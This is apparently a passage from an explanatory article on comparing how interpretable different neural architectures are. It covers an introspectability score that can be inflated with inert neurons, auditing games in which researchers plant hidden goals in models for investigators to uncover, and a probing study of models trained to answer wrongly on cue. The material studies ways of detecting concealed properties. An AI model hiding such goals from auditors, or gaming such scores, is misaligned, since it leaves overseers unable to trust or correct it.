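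Carmichael and colleagues used the score to search among 15,625 possible designs for small convolutional networks. The table shows two searches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Within each row of the table, the best accuracy and the best introspectability generally come from different networks.

| Goal of the search | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
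|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy and introspectability | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |

Searching for both accuracy and introspectability found networks with much higher introspectability, but the typical network became less accurate. Some networks had high introspectability even though they predicted no better than chance. Designs with more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, tended to have higher introspectability, while more accurate designs had more convolutional layers.

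To show that the score is useful, Carmichael and colleagues gave 20% of the images the wrong label and tried to find them by comparing each image's activations with the class averages. When they checked the most suspicious fifth of the images, they found about 20% more of the errors using a network with high introspectability than using one with low introspectability. This is a practical benefit, but the detection method uses almost the same distances as the score, so networks selected for large distances should do well at it. They did not test whether people could explain or predict what either network does.

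Carmichael and colleagues also warn that a developer could cheat by adding parts that do not affect the output. Suppose we add three such neurons to the network in the first example, with averages of (20, 0, 0) for cats, (0, 20, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 20) for lorries. The score rises from 0.21 to 0.95, although the network computes its output exactly as before.

### Searching for a planted property

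Tests of what people can do with their understanding of a model do not require models to have matching parts or comparable activations. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal. Investigators who do not know the property then search for it, and the organisers count how often they succeed. Marks and colleagues ran such games in 2025, and AuditBench (2026) turned the format into a benchmark. These tests mainly compare tools, since investigators use different tools on the same models.

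Paulo and colleagues have already run a simpler planting experiment on two architectures. They trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the text and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recognise the correct answer. Probes trained on easy questions with Alice could identify the correct answer to hard questions with Bob, even though the model answered wrongly.

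For Mamba, these probes generally ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same approach worked on BTLM, so a probe can recover planted knowledge from both designs. But the researchers knew what they had planted and had labelled examples of it, and an investigator in an auditing game has neither advantage.

To compare models instead of tools, the organisers would change the model and keep the tools, the time limit and the hidden properties the same. They might plant each of 20 properties in a copy of a transformer and in a copy of a recurrent model, then assign investigators to the copies at random and give them eight hours each. The share of properties they find in each model would be that model's score. Suppose the results were as follows.

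| | Transformer | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Found by questioning the model | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Found by questioning and examining its activations | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The transformer scores higher in both rows, by 70% to 45% in the second. But access to the activations adds three discoveries for the transformer and six for the recurrent model. As a share of what questioning left undiscovered, these gains are nearly equal, at 3/9 = 33% and 6/17 = 35%. The transformer's higher scores might simply reflect that the recurrent model is better at keeping a secret in conversation.

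The right comparison depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether auditors would catch a hidden goal should look at the totals. Someone who wants to know how well people can understand the internals needs the results of questioning alone as a baseline. This baseline will probably matter a great deal in practice. Barez and colleagues describe language-model agents that investigate other models, some of which only write prompts and study the answers. According to the paper, current internal tools, such as models trained to describe activations in words, have not clearly improved such agents' results. If that held in the game above, the scores would largely reflect how much each model reveals when questioned.

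The planting method could also favour one model. Paulo and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small additions to some of them. In a transformer, these additions might go into the attention heads, which Mamba lacks. If the training leaves a more obvious trace in one architecture, investigators will find the property more often there, even if the rest of the model is no easier to understand. The organisers could reduce this bias by using several planting methods and checking that each property affects both models' behaviour equally often. They still would not know whether goals that develop in ordinary training are as easy to find as planted ones.

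Investigators differ in skill, and most have more experience with transformers. Random assignment balances skill between the models but does not remove the advantage transformers get from being more familiar. Using the same language-model agent for every audit would make the results more consistent, but the agent was probably trained on far more text about transformers than about Mamba, so it may have the same bias. Letting each team choose the best tools for its model would be fairer to unusual architectures, but the score would then depend on how much work others had already put into those tools.

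The scoring rules also need to account for guessing. Investigators who choose from a list of ten possible properties will be right 10% of the time by chance, and if they may submit any number of open-ended guesses, they will eventually name the right one. The organisers should therefore limit the number of answers and include some models with no planted property, to see how often investigators report one anyway.

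Even a well-designed game needs many hidden properties. With 20 independent audits per model, the 25-point gap in the second row has a 95% margin of error of about ±30 points. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points would take roughly 180 audits per model, or 1,440 hours at eight hours each. Agents could make that many audits feasible, so it is worth finding out how their results compare with people's.

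Developers also compare how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading different models' written reasoning.

### Claims that a test could refute

A plausible description of a feature may be harder to refute than a report of a hidden goal, which is either right or wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, because two models may behave identically while using different mechanisms. They want interpretability claims to meet three standards first.

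- A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted test could show to be wrong.
- A reproducible claim comes out the same in repeated analyses and survives small changes to the data or method.
- A predictive claim says how the model will behave under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

In one of their examples, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine word. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine translation. They could describe it as detecting doctors, which would suggest a bias, or as detecting men, which would not. Both descriptions fit all similar data equally well, so repeating the analysis on such data will not show which is correct. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would, because the two descriptions predict different results for it.

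Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods against the standards. One is the concept bottleneck, the type of model on which Guide Labs based Steerling.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The entries are a position paper's judgements, not experimental results, and a particular study may do better or worse than its family. For instance, Gao and colleagues' account of a bracket counter correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had observed. The low mark for autoencoders reflects evidence that their features depend on the data the autoencoders were trained on. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature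 for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

The same standards can apply to comparisons between models. The claim that transformers are more interpretable than recurrent models is too vague to refute. A testable version would be that investigators with the same tools and eight hours will find more planted properties in a particular transformer than in a particular Mamba model. The organisers should state how large the difference must be before they see the scores. To show that the result is reproducible, they would repeat the game with new properties and another planting method.

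They would also need several trained copies of each model, because a single copy may be unusual. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, four of the five Mamba models in the main comparison retrieved the answer in the first layer, or at least showed no sign of retrieving it later, but the fifth retrieved it in the second layer.
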